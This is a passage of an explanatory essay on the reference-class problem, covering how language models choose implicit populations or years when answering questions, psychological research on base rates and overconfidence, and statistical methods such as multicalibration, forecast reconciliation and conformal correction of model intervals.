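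A model counted as having learned the new map if it gave only the new province in at least half of its answers when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold. Without a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers, so they had learned the current answer but didn't use it by default. With a date, six of the 20 gave only the new province every time.

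The Vietnamese and survey results illustrate different rows of this table, which applies when the candidate classes are different years:

| Undated answer and answer for the latest year | Answer for the latest year | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Correct | The model used the latest year |
| Same | Wrong | The model used the latest year and is mistaken about it |
| Different | Correct | The model used another year |
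| Different | Wrong | The model used another year and is also mistaken about the latest |

Most of the 14 models belong in the third row, and the models in the World Values Survey study are closer to the second. A model that ignores the date also produces identical answers, so placing a model in either of the first two rows requires some evidence that dates affect its answers.

The Vietnamese result is less clear-cut because the questions used old addresses, and a question that mentions an abolished district could reasonably be about the old map. So Phan and Nguyen also asked about places by their new names. When a new name had also existed before the reform, one DeepSeek model gave the old province 82% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, however, put the new province first at least 85% of the time. The wording of the question seems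 to have determined which map those two models used.

Phan and Nguyen also found several things that anyone running a naming test should know:

- *Where the date appears.* Twelve models answered with their step-by-step reasoning turned off after a general instruction that stated today's date. Ten of them still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time. Moving the date into the question, as "as of", usually worked better. The World Values Survey study put the year in the question, so its weak effect can't be due to this.
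- *Extra words.* A prefix with no relevant content raised the share of answers in which Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first from 65% to 92% on one set of questions. A naming test should include a meaningless phrase of this kind for comparison.
- *Side effects.* Adding the date made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly move some places to a neighbouring province, although the reform hadn't affected them. On places whose province had stayed the same, their accuracy fell by about 20 points.
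- *Unstable results.* Adding a bland instruction to be a helpful assistant changed some individual results by up to 45 points.

The questions that step 3 discards could help detect these side effects. If two classes have the same correct value, naming one of them shouldn't change a well-informed model's answer. If it does, the name has some effect besides specifying the class.

### Fitting weights over classes

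The naming test looks for one class, but a model may blend several. One can estimate the blend by finding the weights that best reproduce the unnamed answers from the named ones. With two classes, let Uᵢ be the unnamed answer to question i, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ the named answers. The model is

Uᵢ = wAᵢ + (1 − w)Bᵢ + error,

and the value of w with the smallest squared error is

w = Σ(Uᵢ − Bᵢ)(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / Σ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)².

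Suppose a model's answer to the diabetes question is 13% when no population is named, 16% when the question names the United States, and 11% when it names the world. The American weight on this question is 2/5, or 0.4. Suppose the model's corresponding answers for the share of adults with diabetes who don't know they have it are 40%, 28% and 43%. The American weight on that question is 0.2. The two questions together give a weight of 55/250, or 0.22.

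The combined figure is close to 0.2 because the second question has a much larger gap between the classes. Questions with no gap contribute nothing, so collisions need no special handling. But a question in large units, such as average income in dollars, would outweigh all the others unless the answers were rescaled first.

An overall weight of 0.4 could mean that the model blends the classes in every answer, or that it uses American figures for 40% of the questions and world figures for the rest. Calculating w separately for each question distinguishes the two, since a consistent blend gives values near 0.4 and switching gives values near 0 and 1. With three or more classes, many combinations of weights can fit the answer to a single question, so one needs more questions than classes.

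Fitted weights can also suggest that a model is blending groups' answers when it actually lacks information about how the groups differ. Such a model may give a middling answer for every group, which a mixture can easily reproduce. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' accuracy with that of a baseline that gave every demographic group the same central survey answer. The baseline did at least as well in 157 of 164 comparisons. The models' median score was 0.83 for accuracy but only 0.06 for reproducing the differences between groups. Anyone fitting weights should check that the model's answers for named groups differ, and that the blend predicts answers to new questions better than a fixed middling answer does.

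### Asking the model which class it used

Asking a model which reference class it used would take much less work than inferring the class from its answers. Models rarely state it unprompted, at least on the questions in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). Some of these questions lacked a detail needed to identify their subject, and the models attempted 471 answers to them. Only 27 of those answers (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, though this count comes from a text search that may have missed unusual phrasings. Of the 471 answers, 52% were wrong, and the wrong ones expressed doubt about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. Newer models can do better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the mutual fund questions.

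If asked which reference class it used, a model may not describe what it actually did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own behaviour with the behaviour itself. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04. In a comparison that included other models, those models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). The study concludes that models have a general theory of how AI systems behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular. If this extends to reference classes, a model that answers "I assumed the United States" may only be reporting what AI systems usually assume, and asking a different model could work just as well.

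Accurate self-reports can develop with training, but later than the behaviour they describe. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, then asked about those preferences. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 for its choices but only about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its reports. Later it scored 0.92 and 0.83, without explicit training in self-report. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices but scored below zero for faithfulness. A model can therefore estimate diabetes rates well without being good at explaining which rates it used.

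In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models saw a few points from an unknown curve and predicted others. Their predictions sometimes followed a steady trend that the models failed to identify when asked to describe it. In other cases, the models named the trend correctly.

A model can state one year as the current year and write as if it were another. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year implied by a model's writing by having models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". Continuing with "was" treats 1960 as past, and the implied current year is the first year for which a present or future verb is more likely than a past one. The team then told a small model, trained to use such instructions, what the current year was. Across 351 different years, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its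 implied year matched only 1.7% of the time.

Among the other models, the largest Qwen model gave the right year every time, and its implied year matched in 53% of cases. The rest were below 40% on the implied year. So if a prompt mentions 2026 and a model gives 2026 as the year of its diabetes estimate, it may just be repeating the prompt. This gives some support to the objection that naming a year is a weak test, because a date in the prompt may change the year a model gives without changing its estimate.

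A self-report is still useful as a hypothesis to check against the model's answers. In the invented example, the model gave 12% with no class named and 15% for all American cases, so a self-report that it used American adults would contradict its answers. A self-report that it used the world would match the result of the naming test.

### Written reasoning and internal states

Reasoning that a model writes before giving a number is better evidence of the reference class than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the earlier text can affect the number. If the model writes "I'll use the CDC's figure for adults" and then answers 15.8%, it probably used American adults. One could test this by changing "the CDC's figure" to "the world figure" in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If it still answered 15.8%, the stated source evidently didn't determine the number.

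Reasoning isn't always visible, though. Phan and Nguyen found that some services ran models with reasoning even after a request to turn it off. They detected this by checking whether a reply had used more tokens than its visible text could account for. Reasoning can also change the default. On one set of undated questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new Vietnamese province in 51% of its answers without reasoning and 9% with it, partly because it mentioned both provinces more often with reasoning on. Reasoning collected in one setting may therefore be poor evidence of how the model chose a class in the other.

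Researchers with access to a model's internal states can test more directly how a named class affects its answer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested the effect of a named year in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but for 2020 it is Juventus. They ran the model on two versions of a sentence with different years, then copied the internal state at the end of the person's name from one run into the other. The model's preference shifted towards the team for the year the copied state came from, and the teams for other years were hardly affected.

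The year influenced the answer by two routes, one through the model's representation of the person and the other directly from the year to the position where the model produces its answer. Both contributed in most cases, so a probe that examines only one of these places could miss part of the effect.

A general probe for a year might also miss the year a model used. Niwa and colleagues averaged a year's effect on a model's internal state across other people and applied that average to a new person. It reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect of that person's own state. This suggests that a probe for "2020" trained on footballers wouldn't reliably show which year a model used in an answer about diabetes. Culture may generalise better, as it did when Veselovsky and colleagues altered a model's internal states.

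The copying method could be used to run the naming test inside a model. One could copy the internal state from the question about American adults into the question that names no country. If that left the answer unchanged, but copying the state from the question about the world changed it, the model was probably already treating the question as one about Americans. Niwa and colleagues studied only questions that named a year and the models answered correctly, so their results don't show what state an open question would produce.

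## The same dispute about human judgement

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether some famous errors of human judgement are really errors or correct answers about a different reference class. The simplest case is a weather forecast.

### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

"There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" doesn't name a reference class. Meteorologists mean that on three in ten days with conditions like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities which of three readings was best: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region.

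| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Online only | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days reading, and about a quarter chose the time reading. In the European cities, only between a fifth and a third chose days, and more people called it the worst reading than said so of either of the others. Athenians divided fairly evenly among the three. When people explained the forecast in their own words, some in Amsterdam thought it described the amount of rain, and several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

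Most of them understood the number itself and could restate it as three in ten. Some may have learned the wrong reference class from official sources. The Dutch weather institute's website, for example, explained a 10–30% chance of rain as meaning rain "almost nowhere" and a 70–90% chance as meaning rain in almost all regions.

Survey results also depend on which interpretations people can choose from. In 1980, Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, a similar question. Only 3% chose the time interpretation and 3% the area interpretation, but 56% wrongly chose the chance of rain *somewhere* in the forecast area over the chance at any one point. Gigerenzer's team didn't offer the "somewhere" interpretation. A list of candidate reference classes can likewise omit the one a language model used.

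Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who chose days would take an umbrella on a one-hour errand once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose region. But assuming the wrong class can matter more elsewhere. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, and he discovered this only after he changed his wording.

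### The cab problem

In the rain survey, people could say which class they had in mind. When people give only a number, it is harder to tell whether they used a different class or made a mistake. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1977), contains a well-known example. A cab causes an accident at night and drives away. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. A court tests him in similar light on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and he names the right colour 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

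Several hundred people answered versions of this question, and both the median and the most common answer were 80%. The textbook answer is 41%. To see why, imagine that the witness watches 100 of the city's cabs go by at night:

- Of the 15 Blue cabs, he correctly calls 12 Blue.
- Of the 85 Green cabs, he wrongly calls 17 Blue.
- He therefore calls 29 cabs Blue, and 12 of them, or 41%, really are.

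The share of Blue cabs before anyone considers the witness is the *base rate*. People who answer 80% seem to ignore it, which psychologists call the *base-rate fallacy*.

However, 80% is the correct figure for some nearby classes. The witness is right about 80 of the 100 cabs overall, because he is right 96% of the time when he says Green. In the court's test, which used equal numbers of each colour, 80% of the cabs he called Blue were Blue. And 80% is also correct for the accident itself if half of the cabs that have accidents are Blue. If b is the Blue share of cabs in accidents, the probability that the cab was Blue is

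0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

This gives 41% when b is 15% and 80% when b is 50%. The problem states the mix of cabs in the city, and the textbook answer assumes that the mix in accidents is the same.

### Cohen's and Levi's objections

In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that such experiments show people to be irrational. He distinguished how common something is from the tendency of a particular thing to produce an outcome. The numbers of Blue and Green cabs don't tell us how prone any one cab is to accidents, so he thought people could reasonably ignore them. If they start from even odds, the probability that the witness is right is 80%.

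Cohen also gave the example of a patient who has either disease A, which is 19 times as common, or disease B. A test that is right 80% of the time for each disease indicates B. The textbook calculation gives A a probability of 19/23, or 83%. Cohen thought that this figure might suit a health administrator, but that a patient concerned with her own case should trust the test and take the treatment for B.

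Counting the patients makes it hard to agree with him. Of 1,000 such people, 950 have A and 50 have B, and the test indicates B for 190 of those with A and 40 of those with B. If all 230 took the treatment for B, 190 would get the wrong treatment. A patient who knows nothing else about her case has no reason to think she is one of the 40.

If every cab is equally prone to accidents, 15% of the cabs in accidents are Blue, so equal tendencies don't produce even odds here either. Half would be Blue only if each Blue cab had about 5.7 times as many accidents as each Green one.

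The philosopher Isaac Levi made a more careful objection in the early 1980s. He argued that the relevant class is cabs in accidents, and that using the city's figure requires some reason to think accidents are unrelated to colour. Without one, the probability may be indeterminate. If the Blue share of accident cabs could be anything from 10% to 50%, the answer could be anything from 31% to 80%. Kyburg's rule is more permissive and allows the city's 15% to be used, because the Blue share of accident cabs could be anything from 0% to 100%. Levi's commentary *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) stresses the difference between permitting people to use a base rate and requiring them to. His objection weakens the case for 41% but gives no special support to 80%.

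### Testing the even split

Kahneman and Tversky, in their exchanges with Cohen, continued to treat the ordinary rules of probability as the standard for a good answer. They agreed that people pay more attention to a base rate when it seems to have a causal role. *Evidential impact of base rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1982) calls such base rates causal and the others incidental. But in their view, how much evidence should count depends only on how informative it is.

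Their 1977 report already included a test of whether people assume an even split. When the question left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. Someone who assumed that half of the cabs in accidents were Blue should have answered 50%. Adding a witness can't change how many accidents Blue cabs have, so it is inconsistent to use 15% without him and an even split with him.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested a version of the problem that stated the right reference class. The two companies were about the same size, but 85% of cab accidents involved Green cabs. The textbook answer is still 41%. The median answer fell from 80% to 55%, and the share of people who answered exactly 80% fell from 45% to 18%. This partly supports the critics, because people used the base rate more when it described accidents. Even so, the median answer was still above 41%.

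Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, replaced the witness with an injured pedestrian who had heard an intercom in the cab. The smaller company had intercoms in 80% of its cabs and the larger one in 20%. The arithmetic is the same as in the original problem, so anyone who assumed an even split of accidents between the companies should again have answered 80%. The median among 35 people was 48%. Their answers varied widely, but the result is hard to explain if people usually assume an even split. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people ignore information that seems less relevant than something else they know. An eyewitness seems more relevant than the city's mix of cabs, but a statistic about intercoms doesn't.

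Another of Bar-Hillel's problems shows how easy it is to excuse a wrong answer. Among young adults, 80% are married and 20% are single, and the percentage who die by suicide is three times as high among single people. What share of the suicides were single? The answer is 3 × 20 / (3 × 20 + 80), or 43%, but the most common reply was 75%. That reply would be right if the *number* of suicides were three times as high, so perhaps people misread the question. Bar-Hillel tested this by stating the two suicide rates, which should have prevented the misreading, but the pattern of answers hardly changed. She warned that inventing another reading afterwards is "too much like finding a question to fit the answer".

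An alternative reference class therefore has to predict new answers as well as justify old ones. If someone defends a language model's 11% for diabetes as the world figure, the naming test should also indicate that the world is the reference class for other health questions.

### Koehler's review

Later research made the fallacy look less general. Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, concluded that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task and how they represent it. For example, base rates have more influence when people learn them implicitly than they do in many of the classic problems. Koehler also argued that few tasks clearly fit the textbook calculation.

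Other researchers disagreed about how far to take this critique. Connolly's *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) suggests that the base-rate fallacy may be undefined outside experiments that clearly label one fact as the base rate and another as evidence about the case. Thomsen and Borgida, in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and they defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

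Some of this disagreement is about missing facts rather than reasoning. Bar-Hillel herself accepted that someone who knew the rate for the part of town where the accident happened could use it instead of the city's base rate. If that local rate were only an estimate, the city's rate would still matter. The health planner in Ohio faced the same choice between a narrow class and a well-measured one.

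### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

In a typical experiment on overconfidence, people choose between two answers to each question and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence is usually higher than the percentage they get right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991) that people's confidence may be accurate for the class they have in mind, but that the experimenters' questions don't represent that class.

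Suppose a woman has to say which of two German cities is larger and doesn't remember their populations. According to the theory, her reference class is German cities, and she looks for a clue, such as whether only one of the two has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with a team was larger in 91% of such pairs. If she has learned this rate from experience, she chooses the city with the team and reports about 91% confidence.

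If someone asks her how many of the last 50 questions she got right, she thinks instead about how well she usually does on similar quizzes. Her reference class is now sets of quiz questions, which often include items whose obvious clue misleads. For example, most people wrongly think New York is farther north than Rome.

The theory predicts that on a typical quiz, people will be overconfident about single answers but will estimate their total score fairly well. On questions about randomly chosen pairs of cities, it predicts that their confidence in single answers will be accurate but they will underestimate their total score.

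Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with students at the University of Konstanz, 80 in the first experiment and 97 in the second. The *selected* questions were 50 general-knowledge items from an earlier study. For the *representative* questions, the team drew cities at random from all those in West Germany with more than 100,000 people, then used every possible pair of the cities drawn.

| Experiment | Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Share students thought they had right |
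|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | 52.9% | 66.7% | About 50% |
| 1 | Representative | 71.7% | 70.8% | About 53% |
| 2 | Selected | 56.2% | 71.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 | Representative | 75.3% | 78.1% | 63.5% |

Overconfidence was about 14 or 15 points on the selected questions but close to zero on the representative ones. Estimates of the total score showed the opposite pattern, as the theory predicted. They were nearly right for the selected questions and 12 to 18 points too low for the representative ones. Someone who simply had too high an opinion of their knowledge should have overestimated both. In the first experiment, warning students about overconfidence made no difference to their confidence, and offering a prize increased it slightly.

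This is much better evidence for an alternative class than the even split among cabs, because the theory predicted an error nobody had been looking for. But it doesn't show that overconfidence disappears. In the first experiment, students correctly answered 90.8% of the city questions on which they claimed to be certain, and underconfidence at lower confidence levels offset this in the average. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident on the representative questions and 37 were underconfident. Those who could use the full scale from 0% to 100% were overconfident by 3.7 points, about three times the standard error.

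A more serious problem for the theory is that the representative questions were also easier, and people tend to be more overconfident about hard questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and found the same overconfidence on both. They concluded that the selection of questions, not their subject matter, caused the overconfidence. But picking questions that many people got wrong would produce overconfidence whether the cause was selection or difficulty.

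Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky tried to separate the two in 1992 by asking people to compare randomly paired American states. On high-school graduation rates, people were right about half the time but about 66% confident, so they were overconfident even though the pairs were random. A defender of the theory can reasonably answer that it covers only subjects people know from experience, and few people know much about graduation rates in other states. But without a separate measure of familiarity, a defender could explain away any failure in the same way. Joshua Klayman and colleagues found in 1999 that overconfidence was small for questions with two options but much larger when people gave ranges for unknown quantities. Good results on pairs of cities are therefore weak evidence that anyone's 90% intervals are well calibrated.

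Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't always identify the reference class. "Cities in Germany" is an obvious choice for their questions, but most questions allow more than one.

Unrepresentative questions probably explain much, but not all, of the overconfidence in the older experiments. Whoever writes a test chooses a reference class by choosing the questions. In the same experiment, the Konstanz students looked badly overconfident on one set of questions and almost perfectly calibrated on another. A single figure for their overconfidence would have been misleading, as it can be for a language model.

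## Calibration depends on the cases over which it is checked

Calibration can vary between sets of forecasts and also within a single set. A set may be calibrated overall even when groups of cases within it are not, because errors in one group can cancel out errors in another.

### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

Suppose a town's adults fall into four equally large groups, and three forecasters estimate each person's chance of having diabetes. One gives everybody the town's overall rate, another looks only at age, and the third looks only at weight. The numbers are invented:

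| Group | Have diabetes | Same forecast for all | Forecast from age | Forecast from weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, lighter | 2% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| Younger, heavier | 10% | 16% | 6% | 23% |
| Older, lighter | 16% | 16% | 26% | 9% |
| Older, heavier | 36% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Whole town | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The forecaster's 16% for everyone is calibrated for the whole town, but it is ten points too high for the younger half and ten points too low for the older half. The single forecast of 87% for women with the cancer mutation is much the same.

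The age forecaster is also calibrated. Diabetes affects 6% of the people who get a 6% forecast and 26% of those who get a 26% forecast. The weight forecaster's forecasts of 9% and 23% are calibrated too. Yet the two forecasters disagree about every person in the town, by 3 points for half of them and by 17 points for the rest. A younger, heavier adult would get 6% from the age forecaster and 23% from the weight forecaster.

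We can't use the usual calibration test to choose between the forecasters, because it checks each one only on classes of cases to which that forecaster gave the same estimate. Flint the dachshund posed a similar problem because he belonged to two overlapping classes with different rates. Unlike in Flint's case, the town has data on the overlap.

### Consistency with many classes

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert call a model *ε-consistent* with a class S if its average forecast in the class is close to the actual rate:

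|average forecast in S − actual rate in S| ≤ ε.

The age forecaster is perfectly consistent with the class of younger adults. Among heavier adults, however, its average forecast is 16% and the actual rate is 23%, so it is consistent with that class only if we allow an error of seven points.

A model is *multicalibrated* if its average forecast is right within every class in some collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. The classes can overlap, and they can depend on the forecasts themselves, as in "everyone given a 20% chance", so ordinary calibration is a special case. To make a model multicalibrated, one finds a class where the average is wrong, shifts the forecasts there to correct it, and repeats.

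The process has to end because every shift lowers the model's *Brier score*, which can't fall below zero. The score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a person with diabetes and 0 for a person without. Each shift lowers it by an amount roughly proportional to ε² times the share of people in the class.

Multicalibration avoids Reichenbach's problem of choosing a reference class by requiring calibration on every class in a collection, provided each class is large enough to measure. The data required grows slowly with the number of classes but quickly as the rarest class gets smaller, so a class containing a single case still can't be used.

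Different sets of forecasts can pass the same checks, even when there are many. For example, forecasts of 8%, 4%, 10% and 42% for the four groups in the table average out correctly for younger, older, lighter and heavier adults, and for the whole town, but they are six percentage points off in each group.

### Repairing two forecasts

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses disagreement between two models as an additional check. It splits the people whose two forecasts differ by more than ε into two groups, according to which model's forecast is higher. Within each group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so whatever the actual rate is, at least one model's average must miss it by more than ε/2.

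With ε set to five points, the age and weight forecasters would go through these steps:

1. *Find the disagreement.* They differ by 17 points on younger, heavier adults and on older, lighter adults.
2. *Split it by direction.* The weight-based forecast is higher for younger, heavier adults and the age-based one is higher for older, lighter adults. Each group becomes a reference class.
3. *Measure one class.* Among younger, heavier adults, 10% have diabetes. The age forecaster's 6% is off by 4 points and the weight forecaster's 23% is off by 13.
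4. *Repair the worse forecast.* The weight forecaster subtracts 13 points for everyone in this class. The two forecasts, 6% and 10%, are now within five points of each other.
5. *Go on to the next disagreement.* Among older, lighter adults the rate is 16%. The age forecaster is ten points too high and comes down to 16%. That leaves a gap of seven points to the weight forecaster's 9%, which is too low, so the weight forecaster goes up to 16% as well.

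| Group | Have diabetes | Age forecaster, before and after | Weight forecaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, lighter | 2% | 6%, 6% | 9%, 9% |
| Younger, heavier | 10% | 6%, 6% | 23%, 10% |
| Older, lighter | 16% | 26%, 16% | 9%, 16% |
| Older, heavier | 36% | 26%, 26% | 23%, 23% |

After three repairs the forecasters are never more than four points apart, and the procedure stops. The age forecaster's Brier score has fallen from 0.1244 to 0.1219 and the weight forecaster's from 0.1295 to 0.1241. The improvements look small because most of the score comes from uncertainty that nobody in the example can remove. Even a forecaster who knew each group's exact rate would score 0.1186.

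Both are still far too low for older, heavier adults, and by similar amounts, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee agreement but not truth. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God randomly chose, before time began, the half of all days on which it would certainly rain. Records of past rain look the same in both. But if another forecaster could predict the rainy days, anyone forecasting 50% would have to admit that their forecasts could be improved.

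A repair can also make the model fail a check it had passed. The age forecaster's average for the whole town is now 13.5%, although 16% of the adults have diabetes. Roth and Tolbert therefore add each new class to the existing collection, so the final models have to be consistent with every class in it.

They estimate the cost for two models whose Brier scores start at 0.1 or less. To make these agree within five points on 95% of people, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 people's outcomes. These figures leave out constant factors. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, state the limit on the number of rounds with its constant included:

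(B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the starting scores and α is the share of people on whom the models may go on disagreeing. In the same example this allows up to 25,600 rounds. That is a worst case, and a computer could still manage it.

Behzad and colleagues were the first to run the procedure on real data. They used five standard datasets, on subjects such as reoffending, income and credit, and created pairs of models that were about equally accurate but disagreed about many people. The procedure quickly made the models in each pair almost identical. If one model is accurate for a minority group and the others aren't, reconciling them also improves the others' accuracy for that group, as long as the group is large enough to show up in the data.

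### What the repair can't settle

The argument depends on having many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* includes an old puzzle about a rodeo where only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a Boy Scout or a Canadian. He is the only Canadian Boy Scout there, so there are no other cases to average over and no way to correct the estimate.

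Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is in nearly the same position. After reconciliation, two models might agree within one point on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. They answer that people like Kasey are few enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable. This is sensible for the institution, but it doesn't tell Kasey which forecast is right.

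The two sides also have to agree on where the outcomes they check against come from. If their sample over-represents some people, "99%" refers to the sampling procedure and not to the population, so there could be many more Kaseys than it suggests. They can't start the check at all if they disagree about which population to sample. If one side samples American adults and the other samples adults worldwide, each can be right about its own sample, and neither result falsifies the other. They also need to agree on what counts as the outcome, such as whether to include undiagnosed diabetes.

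Suppose two language models answer the diabetes question with 11% and 16%. To reconcile them, we would have to measure the rate among "adults", which requires deciding which adults the question meant. If we used American totals, the procedure would reject the 11% and raise it to about 16%, even if 11% was a good figure for the world. Höltgen's advice to seek calibration on the cases one cares about also leaves that decision open. A benchmark's designers make it for everyone when they write the answer key.

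### FermiEval

Each answer in FermiEval, a benchmark that Epstein and colleagues published in October 2025, is a single power of ten. They took 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and used half to develop corrections and half to test them.

The models' 99% intervals caught only about 65% of the answers, and the confidence level that the prompt requested made almost no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached these levels of coverage:

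| Level requested | Stated intervals | Intervals from token probabilities | Theory with β = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64% |

The last column follows from the team's proposed explanation, the *perception tunnel*. On this theory, the model has a reasonable distribution over possible answers, but on each call it works from only a slice of the distribution and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice contains a share β of the probability, the expected coverage is β times the requested level. When β is 65%, a 99% interval captures 99% of the slice, which is about 64% of the whole distribution.

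This fits the numbers fairly well, but so would a model that produced roughly the same interval whatever level the prompt specified. The two explanations imply different results over repeated calls. If the slice moves from call to call, the intervals should move too, and taking a very low percentile of all the lower limits and a very high percentile of all the upper ones could recover the missing tails. This won't work for a model that keeps repeating the same interval, and Jang and colleagues found that models often repeat themselves when they ought to vary.

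The token probabilities did better than the stated intervals, which suggests that they reflect more of the model's uncertainty than its written replies do. The intervals based on them were still too narrow at the 95% and 99% levels.

### The conformal correction

Epstein and colleagues also applied a general statistical method, *conformal prediction*, which corrects intervals without any theory of why they are wrong. For 99% intervals it works like this:

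1. Collect the model's intervals for 500 questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the answer lies outside the interval, in powers of ten. Answers inside the interval get a negative distance.
3. Sort the 500 distances and take the 496th. (The rule is 99% of 501, rounded up.) Only four misses are larger.
4. Widen every new interval by that distance at both ends.

If the 496th distance were four powers of ten, an interval from a million to a hundred million would become one from a hundred to a trillion. An interval that wide seldom misses but gives little information, so the team also used a score that penalises width. This score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance of any miss, where α is the permitted share of misses. At 99% confidence, missing by one power of ten adds as much to the score as widening the interval by 200 powers of ten. The correction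 lowered the score by an average of 59% for the 99% intervals and 25% for the 90% intervals, and brought coverage close to the requested levels.

The method's guarantee applies when the new questions resemble the ones used to fit the correction as closely as if all of them had been shuffled together. The guaranteed 99% coverage is an average over all such questions. Since every interval is widened by the same amount, coverage could easily be 100% on everyday objects and 98% on astronomy. A correction fitted to powers of ten from a school competition has no guarantee of coverage for diabetes rates.

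The correction also takes the answer key as given. Suppose that for 5% of the questions, the key gives the correct value for a different reference class from the one the model used, and the model's interval misses that value. To reach 99% coverage, the correction has to widen every interval until at least four fifths of these values are covered. The model would then pass as calibrated, but its intervals would be much wider than necessary for the questions it answered. The correction widens intervals whether the misses come from overconfidence or class mismatch, so the final coverage doesn't show which one it made up for.

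The answer key is sometimes wrong. It gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so it would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ pennies laid in rows. A model's interval of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would contain the correct number but be scored as a miss. One wrong entry can't explain a shortfall of 34 points, and the models were surely overconfident, but their real coverage may have been somewhat higher than 65%.

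### Calibrated but uninformative

More recent models have problems with confidence too, at least in a related task. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality. Each model also stated how likely its rating was to fall within a set distance of the human annotators' rating, for example ten points out of 100. The table compares how well the models ranked the texts with the average gap between their stated confidence and their success rate:

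| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Average gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.50 | 34 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 40 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.61 | 47 points |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.59 | 52 points |

The two models that agreed best with people about which texts were more polite or more formal had the least reliable confidence. These models are newer than those in FermiEval, though stronger ones have since appeared. Rating a text is also a different task from estimating a rate in a population.

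Wang and colleagues then tried standard corrections, which adjust a model's stated confidence using a sample of cases with known results. One correction, Platt scaling, often cut the gap from more than 40 points to less than three. It did so largely by moving every confidence level close to the model's overall success rate, much as the forecaster gives everyone in town 16%. The adjusted numbers are calibrated over the whole set of texts, but a researcher can't use them to decide which ratings to trust.

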